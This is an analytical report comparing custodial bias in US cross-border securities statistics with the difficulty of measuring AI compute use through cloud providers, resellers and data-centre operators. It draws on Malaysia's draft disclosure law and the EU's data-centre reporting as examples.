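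Bertaut and Judson (2023) measured the effect in *Measuring U.S. Cross-Border Securities Flows*. In 2022, 85% of all recorded trading in Treasuries was with the UK, other European countries and the Caribbean. Excluding the custody and fund centres of Belgium, Luxembourg and Ireland, those places had only about a quarter of foreign-held Treasuries. The UK alone accounted for 26% of trading but 8.5% of holdings, according to the data behind their charts. The difference was too large and too persistent to be mainly the result of some investors trading more often than others.

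Federal Reserve economists Bertaut, Griever and Tryon tried to correct this bias. They started from the holdings in one survey, added each month's net purchases, adjusted for price changes and compared the result with the next survey. Their estimates were consistently too high for the UK and generally too low for the euro area, because London firms often bought for euro-area clients. They used these errors to adjust their projections. For the euro area, this raised the projected increase in holdings in the second half of 2005 from about $70 billion to about $200 billion.

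Bertaut and Judson later stopped using the reported trades altogether and calculated them from holdings:

estimated net purchases = change in holdings − change in value − other known changes

If a country's holdings rise from $500 billion to $530 billion and price increases account for $10 billion of the rise, its investors must have bought about $20 billion. For several years, the Federal Reserve and the official balance of payments used estimates calculated this way.

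In November 2022, the Treasury expanded the SLT to require the firms that reported holdings to report purchases and sales too, and to assign each trade to the country of the ultimate buyer or seller. In *Measuring U.S. Cross-Border Securities Flows* (2025), Bertaut and Judson compared the new reports with their own estimates for February 2023 to July 2025. The average monthly difference was between 0.2% and 1.3% of holdings, depending on the type of security. Even a small error relative to holdings can change the sign of a flow. For the first five months, their method implied that foreigners had sold about $175 billion of US shares, while respondents reported net purchases of $133 billion. The likely cause was the stock index they used to estimate price changes, which is a poor guide to the value of shares in hedge funds. In *The CSLT* (2026), McCallum, DeMane and colleagues still consider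 the holdings data more precise than the trading data.

The new form reduced the bias in trades, and Asia's share of recorded trading rose. But Bertaut and Judson point out in both notes that it did not remove custodial bias. A New York custodian that sees only a Brussels bank will now report the Chinese insurer's purchase as Belgian instead of British. Trades and holdings therefore agree better, but both can be wrong about the owner. An instruction to report the ultimate buyer helps only if the respondent knows who that is, and a cloud provider that rents chips to a reseller may know no more than the custodian.

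### Comparing the US figures with other countries' surveys

Statisticians can measure custodial bias using data from the owners' own governments. In an annual survey coordinated by the International Monetary Fund, about 70 countries report the foreign securities that their residents own. Italy's statisticians ask Italian investors, so an Italian's American bond should appear under Italy even if a Swiss bank holds it in custody. Bertaut, Griever and Tryon compared these surveys with the US figures for the participating countries.

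The surveys leave out central banks' reserves, which contain a lot of American debt. The three economists therefore added an estimate of those reserves for each country, based on the IMF's aggregate data. For long-term US debt at the end of 2004, the totals were $3,094 billion from the owners' side and $3,131 billion from the American side, a difference of about 1%.

The breakdown by country was much worse. The US figures for Belgium, the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Germany were too high by about $660 billion, or 21% of the American figure. The US figures were too low by more than $480 billion for another group of countries, which included Japan (more than $120 billion), France, Italy, Hong Kong and the UK. Some of the debt that the US recorded in Belgium and Luxembourg probably belonged to investors in this second group, and some may have belonged to investors in countries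 outside the survey.

Custodial bias attributes bonds to the wrong foreign country but doesn't change the total that foreigners own, so that total can be nearly right even when a fifth of it is attributed to the wrong country. Still, the near match in 2004 makes the data look somewhat better than they are. More than a third of the owners' figure was the estimate for reserves, and the American and owners' totals had differed by $204 billion, or 11%, in 2001. For shares, the American total exceeded the owners' total by $497 billion in 2004, about a quarter of the American figure. Bertaut, Griever and Tryon attribute this mainly to owners' surveys missing some investors.

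This comparison is more informative than checking the SLT against the Treasury's annual survey, because the same custodians supply most of the data for both. A custodian that lists the Brussels bank as the holder on one form will do the same on the other.

### Bonds missing from the US total

The total can also be wrong. Barth, Beltran and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade*, found that the TIC data appeared to miss about $1.4 trillion of Treasuries held by hedge funds in the Cayman Islands at the end of 2024. That is about a sixth of the $8.2 trillion that the US recorded for all foreign holders in mid-2024.

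The economists, several of them at the Federal Reserve, instead used Form PF, which advisers to private funds file with the US securities regulator. They estimated from it that Cayman hedge funds held $1.85 trillion of Treasuries, up $1 trillion since 2022. The TIC data showed no comparable rise. The TIC figures also did not fall in March 2020, when hedge funds sold large amounts of Treasuries.

The likely cause is how the funds borrow. In the "basis trade", a fund buys Treasuries and sells Treasury futures (contracts to deliver them later) to profit from a small difference in price. It finances the purchase through a repurchase agreement, or repo, handing the bonds to a lender for cash and agreeing to buy them back.

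Under the SLT instructions, the fund's custodian should report these bonds as if the fund still held them. But the custodian may see only that the bonds left the account, as they would in a sale. If the lender is American, its custodian will not report the bonds as foreign-owned either, so they are missing from the foreign total.

Barth and colleagues tested this explanation by adding repo borrowing back to the TIC figures. Much of it passes through the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC), an American clearing house that becomes the legal counterparty to both the lender and the fund. An American lender's loan to a Cayman fund may therefore not show up as foreign lending. Adding the borrowing through FICC, about $908 billion at the end of 2024, closed much of the gap with Form PF, and adding the repo loans that American banks reported closed nearly all the rest. This is good evidence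 but not proof, because not all the borrowing through FICC is by Cayman funds and the economists estimated the Form PF figure. The official investigation was still under way when they wrote.

The missing bonds also distort other statistics. The Federal Reserve calculates American households' Treasury holdings by subtracting every other group's holdings from the total, so it attributed to households $1.4 trillion that should have been recorded as Cayman Islands holdings. The error is less than 1% of household net worth, but it raised the published personal saving rate by an average of about 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, when that rate averaged 8%.

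Repo and securities lending can also cause double counting. If an American borrows a bond from a foreign investor and sells it to another foreigner, both foreigners count as holders of the same bond. The Treasury treats both reports as correct under its instructions. It has considered recording a negative holding for the borrower, but that would probably require a very large number of borrowers to report.

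If the missing bonds were counted, the Cayman Islands would have been the largest foreign holder of Treasuries at the end of 2024, ahead of Japan. It still ranked sixth in the official figures in June 2026, with $453 billion.

### Assets that no owner's country records

Checking the figures against data from the owners' countries works only if those countries know about the assets. The economist Gabriel Zucman's *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (2013) examines what happens when they don't. Suppose a French resident keeps undeclared American shares in a Swiss bank. The US records the shares as foreign-owned, probably listing them under Switzerland. Swiss statisticians leave them out of Switzerland's assets because they belong to a foreigner, and French statisticians don't know they exist. Global statistics then show a liability with no matching asset.

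Zucman added up all countries' cross-border assets in shares and bonds and compared the total with their liabilities. The two totals should be equal, because each security held across a border is an asset of one country and a liability of another. Even after he estimated the assets of large investors such as China that did not publish full figures, liabilities exceeded assets by about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2008.

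He also used Swiss central bank data on the securities that foreigners kept in Swiss banks. Shares in investment funds, especially Luxembourg funds, made up a large part of both these securities and the worldwide gap. That supports his view that the missing assets belonged mostly to households with offshore accounts. He concluded that about 8% of households' financial wealth was in tax havens and that official statistics missed three quarters of it.

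Under Zucman's assumptions about who owned the missing assets, the correction changed the eurozone from a net debtor to a net creditor and reduced American net debt. Those assumptions are the weakest part of the estimate, because the comparison shows how much is missing but not who owns it. Ordinary errors also contribute to the gap. Bertaut, Griever and Tryon noted in 2006 that small investors can easily buy securities abroad without using a large domestic institution, so cross-border assets are probably undercounted worldwide even without tax evasion.

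In these cases, the custody chain causes a different error from the one in the Belgian example. If China's statistics include the insurer's bonds, comparing Chinese and American records can reveal that Belgium's figure is too high. If they don't, the American total still includes the bonds, but no comparison of national records will show that the owner is Chinese.

### Residence and nationality

Statistics can mislead even when they record the right legal entity. TIC data classify investments by residence, the country where a company or fund is legally established. Chinese companies often sell shares to foreigners through a shell company in the Cayman Islands, and the US records an American's purchase of those shares as an investment in the Cayman Islands. Classifying by nationality instead assigns the shell to its parent company's country.

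In *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (2021), Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger matched securities issued in tax havens to the issuer's ultimate parent and recalculated how much each country had invested in every other. They found that official figures understated American investment in Chinese companies by nearly $600 billion. The same figures overstated China's net creditor position by about 50%, because they left out much of what Chinese companies owed foreigners through their offshore shells. The US Treasury now publishes Americans' holdings of foreign securities by nationality as well as by residence.

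The method works well for issuers because investors need to know whose shares they are buying, so each security has a public identity that researchers can trace to a parent. Owners have no similar public identity. A New York custodian's records may list a Brussels bank, and knowing that bank's parent does not help researchers find its Chinese client. Reassigning a company to its parent can correct for shell companies, but only after someone has identified the company at the end of the chain.

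For funds, the choice of convention can change the total for foreign holdings. Treasuries held by a Cayman hedge fund with mostly American investors are foreign-owned by residence, but they could count as American-owned if statisticians looked through to the investors. The Treasury Department says Americans may own some of the Caribbean holdings. If a reporting form asks for both the legal holder and its parent, and the respondent knows both, statisticians can publish either version.

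## What cloud providers can report about their customers

A cloud provider can count the chips and hours its customers use, because their work runs on machines it controls. To identify a customer, though, it relies mostly on what the customer says, much as a New York custodian learns who owns a bond only from the client that opened the account.

Other firms that handle AI chips know less. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's approval programme for data centres, one company could own the building, another could guard it, and others could own the computing equipment, control electronic access to it and use the compute, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Each keeps different records, so the quality of a report depends on which of them has to file it.

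### What each firm's records show

This table covers what each kind of firm would normally know without asking its customers for anything new.

| Firm | Chips | Hours | Direct customer | Customer's owner | Purpose of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that owns its chips | Yes, by model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | In part |
| Cloud provider that leases its chips | Yes, from its lease | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | In part |
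| Colocation operator | Not reliably | No, only electricity | Yes, the tenant | Sometimes | No |
| Reseller | Yes, the number it rents | Yes, from its bills | Yes | Sometimes | Only what the customer says |
| Company selling access to a model | Yes, its own total | Yes, but not by customer | Yes | Rarely | In part, from the requests |

The evidence is best for cloud providers. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of firms such as Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. Providers already record the type and number of machines each customer requests and how long it has them, because they need these figures for billing, and customers can hardly falsify them. Providers also hold names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses from which customers log in, but customers can fake much of this. Providers monitor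 power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working, and some measure how busy each chip is. They don't normally inspect customers' code or data.

Providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units from days to months, so they could report a customer's chip-hours for almost any period. When they rent out "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer runs all the software, they know less about how hard the chips work. They still control the network and can measure power, but they lose the easiest way to see activity inside the machine.

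Microsoft will rent Nscale's chips at Narvik and will be able to report who uses them and for how long. Nscale can report that it owns 30,000 chips and rents them to Microsoft, but it will have no contract with OpenAI or any other Microsoft customer. Officials could therefore ask owners how many chips they have, and ask the firm that signs the last rental contract who its customers are and how many hours they use. If officials published the chip counts and hours separately, neither figure would count the same machines twice.

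A colocation operator has much less to report. YTL Power, a Malaysian company with data centres in the state of Johor, says it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity there, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). An operator like this knows its tenant's name and electricity use, but cannot work out the number of chips from that. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its rated power. Even if both did, and the operator could meter the chips separately, 7 megawatts could mean 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have almost 60% more TPP.

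A reseller knows its customers as well as any cloud provider does, but it may know little about the machines if its supplier runs them. It may also reserve chips for a year and rent them out by the day, in which case it will buy more chip-hours than it sells.

A company usually sells access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The company knows how many chips it rents or owns, who its API customers are, and how many tokens each one uses, but these records don't link particular customers to particular chips.

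### How much a provider can tell about purpose

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to or from the internet. Serving users involves constant internet traffic, so a provider should often be able to tell it apart from training.

Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group used records of more than 3,000 jobs from the MIT Supercloud Dataset and distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even at that accuracy, a provider that checked 2,000 jobs a month would misclassify about 100. The patterns also change as developers change their methods. Reinforcement learning mixes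 training with generating attempts at a task, so its pattern probably resembles, in part, that of serving users.

A provider's figures also give only an upper limit on the compute used for any single job. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, total compute during development can be two to four times what the training itself takes. The customer's training run would then take between 0.8 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which could be below or above the EU's threshold. Denain and Wu's more recent figures for OpenAI suggest that the run could be smaller still. Officials who want to know what the compute was used for should ask the customer and use the provider's records to judge whether the answer is plausible.

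### Proposals for customer checks and record keeping

Under Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's 2023 scheme for know-your-customer checks, a cloud provider would use billing records to convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a customer running 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would trigger the warnings after 146 and 234 days and reach the threshold after 292. If the provider assumed peak speed instead, it would calculate that the customer reached the threshold after 117 days. A customer that had not passed the checks when its running total reached the threshold would lose access.

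The cloud provider would check the company's registration, address, directors and tax number, and the name, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. It would also ask what the compute was for and, "where relevant", investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised to run only finished models but seemed to be training one. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for instance by being on a US sanctions list or having unclear funding.

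Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, so the scheme would have applied to only a handful of models at first. They also thought large orders would rarely surprise providers, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay.

*Governing Through the Cloud* builds on that scheme and gives providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying customers' claims and cutting off customers that break the rules. Record keeping requires little new work because providers mostly retain data they already collect. Verification requires active checks. For example, if a developer says it used its chips to train several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares this claim with the activity it recorded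 and reports any serious mismatch to the regulator.

Most of the records would stay with the provider until a regulator asked for them or the provider suspected a violation. Heim and colleagues also suggest giving governments aggregated, anonymous figures on compute use. These figures would be the closest thing in either proposal to a national statistic, and providers could produce them from the billing records alone.

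The customer checks would help much less with statistics, because they apply only to the largest customers. Suppose a cloud has one customer with 50,000 chips and 500 customers averaging 100 each. The provider would identify the large customer's owner, but for the other half of its compute it would have only the names on the bills. This gap is acceptable for alerts, but to break down a country's compute by the nationality of its users, officials would need at least the parent company's name for many of the smaller customers.

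Both proposals rely on providers to share information about their customers, because a customer could stay below the threshold at each of several clouds. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing, although American authorities have said that well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The problem would not arise if a statistical agency added up the reports, using a common ID number for each customer, because no provider would learn anything about its competitors.

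### Confidentiality, cost and customers who leave

Privacy is a selling point for cloud companies, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim expect the industry to react strongly to any requirement that weakens this privacy. They reply that the scheme needs only the type of chips, how they are networked and the hours of use, all of which the provider knows from the order. Heim and colleagues add that the EU's data protection law covers people's data much more strictly than companies' data. That makes it easier to report chip-hours, but not the home addresses of beneficial owners, which a statistical form can leave out.

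Chip-hours can be commercially sensitive too. If a country had only two large customers and published their combined total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. According to The Straits Times, Royce Tan of MBSB Research thinks Malaysia's immediate priority should be a secure and confidential way to report that lets the authorities identify the affected data centres without exposing sensitive information.

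Some customers may trust their cloud provider but not its government. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work when told to. The EU's top court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. In the IMF's investment survey, Italian investors similarly report to Italian statisticians. This arrangement would suit statistics better than alerts, since the US government could produce a national total from anonymous figures.

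Cost is a serious objection, given what banks spend. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. They reply that their scheme would affect few customers and only the best-resourced providers, and that customers already have the ownership documents because their banks ask for them. This is convincing for a threshold at the level of the largest training runs, but less so for a national total, which might require small clouds to report on hundreds of customers. A statistical agency could keep the cost down by copying Egan and Heim's idea of light checks on everyone and thorough ones above a threshold. It could require a name, a country and chip-hours for every customer, and the parent company only for larger ones.

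Even a cheap reporting rule can fail if nobody enforces it. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

The hardest objection to answer is that customers will move to providers abroad, because they can rent compute from almost anywhere. Egan and Heim accept that a US-only scheme would push some customers to countries with lighter rules and could erode America's lead in cloud computing. Their main answer is an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues consider a tougher "club approach", in which countries get advanced chips only if they oversee compute. They warn that this could hurt American chip firms and would work only while the US and its partners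 lead in chips.

The November 2026 US rule makes it harder for some customers to avoid disclosure by moving their work to another country. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, so a Chinese company gains little by moving from Malaysia to a country without a disclosure law. But it calls for checking customers only for links to China and the other embargoed countries, so a French company that disliked a French reporting duty could still move its work to Norway.

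If the French company moves its work to Norway, the French economy suffers, but the effect on statistics depends on what they measure. A count of compute used in France correctly falls, because the work has left. A count of compute used by French companies becomes too low, unless Norway reports the company's use or France asks the company directly.

### Cloud providers and custodians compared

| Point | Custodian | Cloud provider |
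|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Knows what is in its accounts, but can lose track of bonds that clients hand over in repos | Knows which machines it has and meters their use |
| Location | Knows where the account is, which reveals little about the owner | Knows which site the chips are at |
| Same asset counted twice | Possible when an investor lends a bond and the borrower sells it | Possible when both a provider and a reseller file |
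| View along the chain | Direct client | Direct customer |
| How fast holders change | Often slowly | Sometimes within hours |
| Large holders with no outside intermediary | Some, which file for themselves | Many, including Google and Meta |
| Figures from the owner's or user's own country | An annual survey in about 70 countries | No similar survey |

Cloud providers are better placed to report how much compute their customers use. If an owner moved chips without updating its register, the chips could drop out of a count, as the Cayman hedge funds' Treasuries seem to have done. Chip-hours are much less likely to go uncounted, because a provider that loses track of a customer's machines also loses the customer's payments.

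The meters don't record who ultimately uses the chips. If a Shanghai start-up rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia through a reseller in Singapore, the Malaysian provider will record a Singaporean customer, just as the New York custodian recorded Belgium. A shell company would hide the start-up in the same way, and it costs little compared with renting 5,000 chips. Heim and colleagues warn that AI may also make business documents easier to forge. Egan and Heim hope that officials could investigate suspicious customers individually, because there are so few very large ones.

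Many cloud providers have a strong reason to question their customers, because under the November 2026 US rule they could otherwise lose their supply of chips. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban resale and use by companies from restricted countries, and that let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate service. It also advises tracking the TPP allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. Some providers may already classify their customers by nationality. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA (2026), and a partner can't comply without knowing which customers are Chinese.

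Checks on whether customers are linked to China or another restricted country don't give statisticians the full breakdown by country they need. A reseller can satisfy the checks by showing that none of its customers has such links, without saying whether they are Indian, Japanese or Australian. A government that wants the breakdown has to require it separately.

Many of the largest compute users have no outside provider. When Google trains a model on its own chips, no independent party meters the work. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem where a provider has close financial ties to a developer, as Amazon has with Anthropic, because both gain from the developer's progress and could agree on a false report. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. Companies have less incentive to lie if their figures are used only for statistics. But a few companies own most of the world's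 AI compute, so an error in one company's self-report could outweigh errors by hundreds of small clouds.

The biggest disadvantage is probably that nobody regularly asks companies how much AI compute they rent abroad. Economists discovered how much custodial data misstated where American bonds were held by comparing the data with what investors in other countries reported. Without a similar survey of compute users, a Malaysian figure for Singaporean customers could be badly wrong, with no other source to check it against.

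### Where look-through should stop

Look-through is a duty to report the ultimate user or its parent company as well as the direct customer. It needs a stopping point, because almost every firm that uses compute serves somebody else. For statistics, the best stopping point is the first party that decides what the chips compute.

In the first, a Malaysian cloud rents 5,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents 3,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, 1,200 to a university in Jakarta and the remaining 800 chips to 60 small firms. The reseller decides nothing about the computing, so look-through should continue to its customers. Malaysia can't easily compel a Singaporean company to file, but it can require the Malaysian cloud to obtain the information as a condition of the rental. The US rule has a similar effect because it covers access through an intermediary, as The National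 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The reseller may fear that the cloud will poach customers whose names it learns. The reseller could instead send the names directly to the statistical agency, with a reference number that matches the cloud's report. Officials could also limit the duty to users with more than 1,000 chips. They would then record 3,000 chips for China, 1,200 for Indonesia and 800 for unknown users. Without a category for unknown users, the cloud would probably report the 800 chips as Singaporean, and readers of the statistics could not tell that this was a guess.

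The second case is a Singapore subsidiary that rents 1,000 chips, which its parent's engineers in Shanghai use. By the rule above, the parent is the user. The provider may suspect this because the logins come from Shanghai, but customers can disguise their location, and a subsidiary may have its own staff in China. It would be simpler for the provider to report both the company that signs the contract and its ultimate parent, which is the company that matters under the US rule. Statisticians could then publish figures by residence and by nationality, as the US Treasury does for Americans' foreign securities.

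Look-through should not go beyond the parent to its shareholders. A company could have four beneficial owners in four countries, each holding 25%. Their names are useful for finding criminals, but a statistician could not use them to assign the chips to a country. The shareholders may also never have used the company's computers.

The third case is a firm that uses a model through an API without renting chips. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their scheme, though they say similar oversight could extend to them. The US rule is broader because it also covers compute used to supply models to companies from restricted countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes.

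Statistics should attribute rented chips to the model company that runs them, without tracing their use further to that company's customers. The model company chooses the chips and the model, and it may handle many customers' requests on the same machines. Suppose it runs 20,000 chips and one customer buys 5% of the tokens. Assigning 1,000 chips to that customer would be arbitrary, because tokens from a large model take more computing than tokens from a small one, and some chips are idle at night. The cloud provider also couldn't make the calculation, since it doesn't have the model company's customer list.

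The unit of sale is a practical test of who uses the chips. A customer counts as the user if it pays for a number of chips or chip-hours, but not if it buys tokens. A bank that reserves 1,000 chips to run a model for itself alone would count as a user, even if the model's developer manages the software. The test doesn't determine whose compute it is when a cloud company sells a developer's model to its own customers. Epoch AI assigns that compute to the developer if the developer pays for it, which is a reasonable approach.

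### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is drafting a disclosure law for data centres while investigating a case that shows why such a law is difficult. The draft would require data centre operators to disclose the location and operator of each site, their "hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud and internet companies), the number of GPUs coming in and their electricity use. The duty would continue after a project's approval. Of the 117 data centre projects Malaysia had approved by November 2026, 55 were operating.

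Johari, the trade minister, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that his ministry would collect the details it lacks about operators' customers "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. He reminded operators that the US rule was already in force, though his ministry was still seeking clarification from Washington and had not issued an official notice. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the law, expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves.

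Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in one of YTL's Johor data centres, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. YTL Power denied that its sites had helped pass Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, calling such reports "completely untrue", and said the US rule did not affect its colocation services. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export controls "extremely seriously", according to The Vanguard USA. In November 2026, the US added Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

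If the New York Times is right, the user recorded for the chips would depend on how far a check went beyond the direct customer. YTL's tenant would be Speedmatrix, in Malaysia. Company filings lead from Speedmatrix to Megaspeed and then to Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, which are both in Singapore, so a check of ownership alone would have recorded a Singaporean user. Identifying Alibaba would have required asking who directed the work. The filings also show that a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as security. A lender is not necessarily a user, but an official who saw that loan would have had good reason to ask who directed the work.

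YTL might have had nothing to report about Alibaba even if the law had been in force. Alibaba is large enough to be a hyperscale customer, but it would have been Speedmatrix's customer, not YTL's. The draft would cover it only if "customer" included tenants' customers, or if Speedmatrix counted as an operator with its own duty to file. Chip counts have the same gap. In the re-export cases Johari has described, the tenants imported the GPUs, and a building's operator may never see its tenants' purchases.

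The simplest correction would be to require any tenant with AI chips above a threshold to file its own report, and the colocation operator only to name its tenants and report their electricity use. Officials could then look for tenants that had not filed. They could also estimate how many chips remained in the country by subtracting exports from imports, since Malaysia has required permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. This would still miss smuggled chips and all chips other than GPUs under US export controls, since the disclosure duty covers only those GPUs.

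Any list of companies would need regular updates. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority is advising data centres not to host or serve the seven companies on the US list. One of them, MSFusion, was a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed in 2024, according to Megaspeed, but by 2026 its only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings. An operator that checked the owner only when the tenant moved in would now have the wrong parent on file.

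## Collecting and checking the reports

Malaysia's disclosure law is still a draft, but the European Union has collected compulsory reports on individual data centres since 2024. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report every year on each site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, the combined rated demand of its servers, storage and network equipment. About 340 H100s and their servers would reach that level. The reports mostly cover energy, water and waste heat, so they can't be used to calculate total compute. But any compute reporting scheme would face the same problems of finding respondents, getting them to report and checking their answers.

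### Building a register

Officials need a list of the firms that must report before they can pursue those that haven't. No EU country could say how many data centres it had, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by consultants. The assessment estimates the EU total at 2,199, largely from an online directory that operators join voluntarily. Since 770 data centres reported, it puts the response rate at 35%.

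That is not the share of obliged operators that complied, because both the 2,199 sites and the 770 reporting sites include some below 500 kilowatts. The reports include smaller sites partly because German law requires reporting from 300 kilowatts. About 600 of the reporting sites were above 500 kilowatts, but the number among the 2,199 is unknown. If all 2,199 were that large, about 28% of those with a duty to report did so, and if half were, about 55% did. The directory specialises in colocation sites, so it probably misses some private data centres, which would make the true rate lower. The count for Germany is also uncertain. The consultants use 456 data centres in their main table and 529, from another directory, in a worked example.

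A compute register could start from chip sellers' customer lists, import and licence records, and electricity networks' lists of large connections. Each source would include firms that others miss. For example, a cloud company that rents space in someone else's building appears in a chip seller's records but not in the network's. Everyone on the register should have to reply, if only to confirm that they are below the threshold. The 2024 US proposal had a similar rule for firms with nothing more to report. Officials also need the register because they can't fine a firm they don't know about.

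### Writing questions that firms can answer

On the EU form, operators should report the power demand of their installed IT equipment, but if they can't determine it, they may report the maximum IT load that the building can support. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires them to say which measure they used. A building designed for 10 megawatts and holding 4 megawatts of servers could therefore appear in the data as either 10 or 4 megawatts. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, Germany requires operators to report the building's maximum load. The association wants everyone to use that measure, which would make sites comparable, but the demand of the installed equipment is closer to the amount of compute.

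The form also asks for the computing capacity of a site's servers, which is its closest question to a compute statistic, but this has worked badly. The Uptime Institute, a technical organisation for data centres, found in early 2025 that several operators were reporting their servers' energy efficiency instead of their capacity. The usual capacity measures also cover ordinary processors but not GPUs, so the results can't sensibly be added together. The Uptime Institute suggested measuring GPU servers in trillions of operations a second and having operators name the measure they used. That figure would still depend on the precision of the operations, which is another reason to ask for the chip model and the number of chips.

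Some respondents misunderstood what counted as one data centre. The regulation requires a separate report for each location, but one colocation operator in the Netherlands combined nine data centres in a single form. Its totals for energy and water may be correct, but nobody can use them to compare the nine sites or check one site's energy use against its electricity meter.

Operators had guidance from the start, including webinars and answers to common questions, but 75% of the 71 people who answered a poll at one of the consultants' workshops rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. The European Commission's current manual and reporter guide date from September 2025, after the deadlines for the first two rounds. Testing a draft form on a dozen firms of different kinds would have revealed many of these problems earlier, at little cost.

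### Data that only the tenants have

Of the data centres that reported, 54% were colocation sites, whose operators must report the capacity of servers they neither own nor control. The operators can measure electricity and water themselves, so the gaps are mainly in the IT data. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the organisations behind the Commission's study, made the same point in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

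The regulation lets operators collect the figures from their tenants through an anonymous internal system. The Uptime Institute calls this system unworkable. Some tenants refused to supply the data, saying they had no legal obligation to share it, and some rejected contract clauses that would create one. At least two very large tenants told operators to treat all reporting data as confidential for buildings where the tenant was the sole occupant. Anonymity can't help much in such a building, because the operator knows whose figures it is receiving. Operators also have no way to check the figures that tenants do supply.

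For the first two rounds, operators that couldn't get the data could give a partial figure for computing capacity and state what percentage of the computer room's floor area it covered. Scaling up such a figure by floor area, so that 60 units of capacity on 60% of the floor becomes 100, could give a very wrong result. The consultants treat anything between 0.02 and 200 kilowatts per square metre as realistic, a ten-thousandfold range, and a small area of AI servers can have more computing capacity than a large hall of ordinary ones.

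The Uptime Institute recommends that tenants report directly to the EU database, which would make them legally responsible for their own data. It suggests a threshold of 200 or 250 kilowatts of rated IT power. DIGITALEUROPE instead proposes that the Commission run a secure platform where landlord and tenant each fill in their part of the same report, linked by its reference number, without seeing the other's entries. The two ideas work well together because the reference number would let officials match a tenant's chips to the building's electricity use, and the legal duty would remove the tenant's main reason for refusing to provide data.

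### Late and missing reports

Response rates in the first round varied widely between countries. This table shows the rates for some countries, using the consultants' estimates of the number of data centres.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
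| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Germany supplied 44% of the reports, and the reporting rate for the other 26 countries together was 25%. An EU average from these data therefore describes Germany much better than it describes Sweden or Italy. Six countries supplied no usable data, including Estonia, which sent ranges instead of exact figures. Five others reported on only one or two data centres each.

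The deadline was 15 September 2024, but reports were still arriving in June 2025. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland had trouble setting up a collection system. Some operators had technical problems, especially when uploading many reports at once. The consultants contacted authorities and industry associations in countries with few or no reports, and received one reply.

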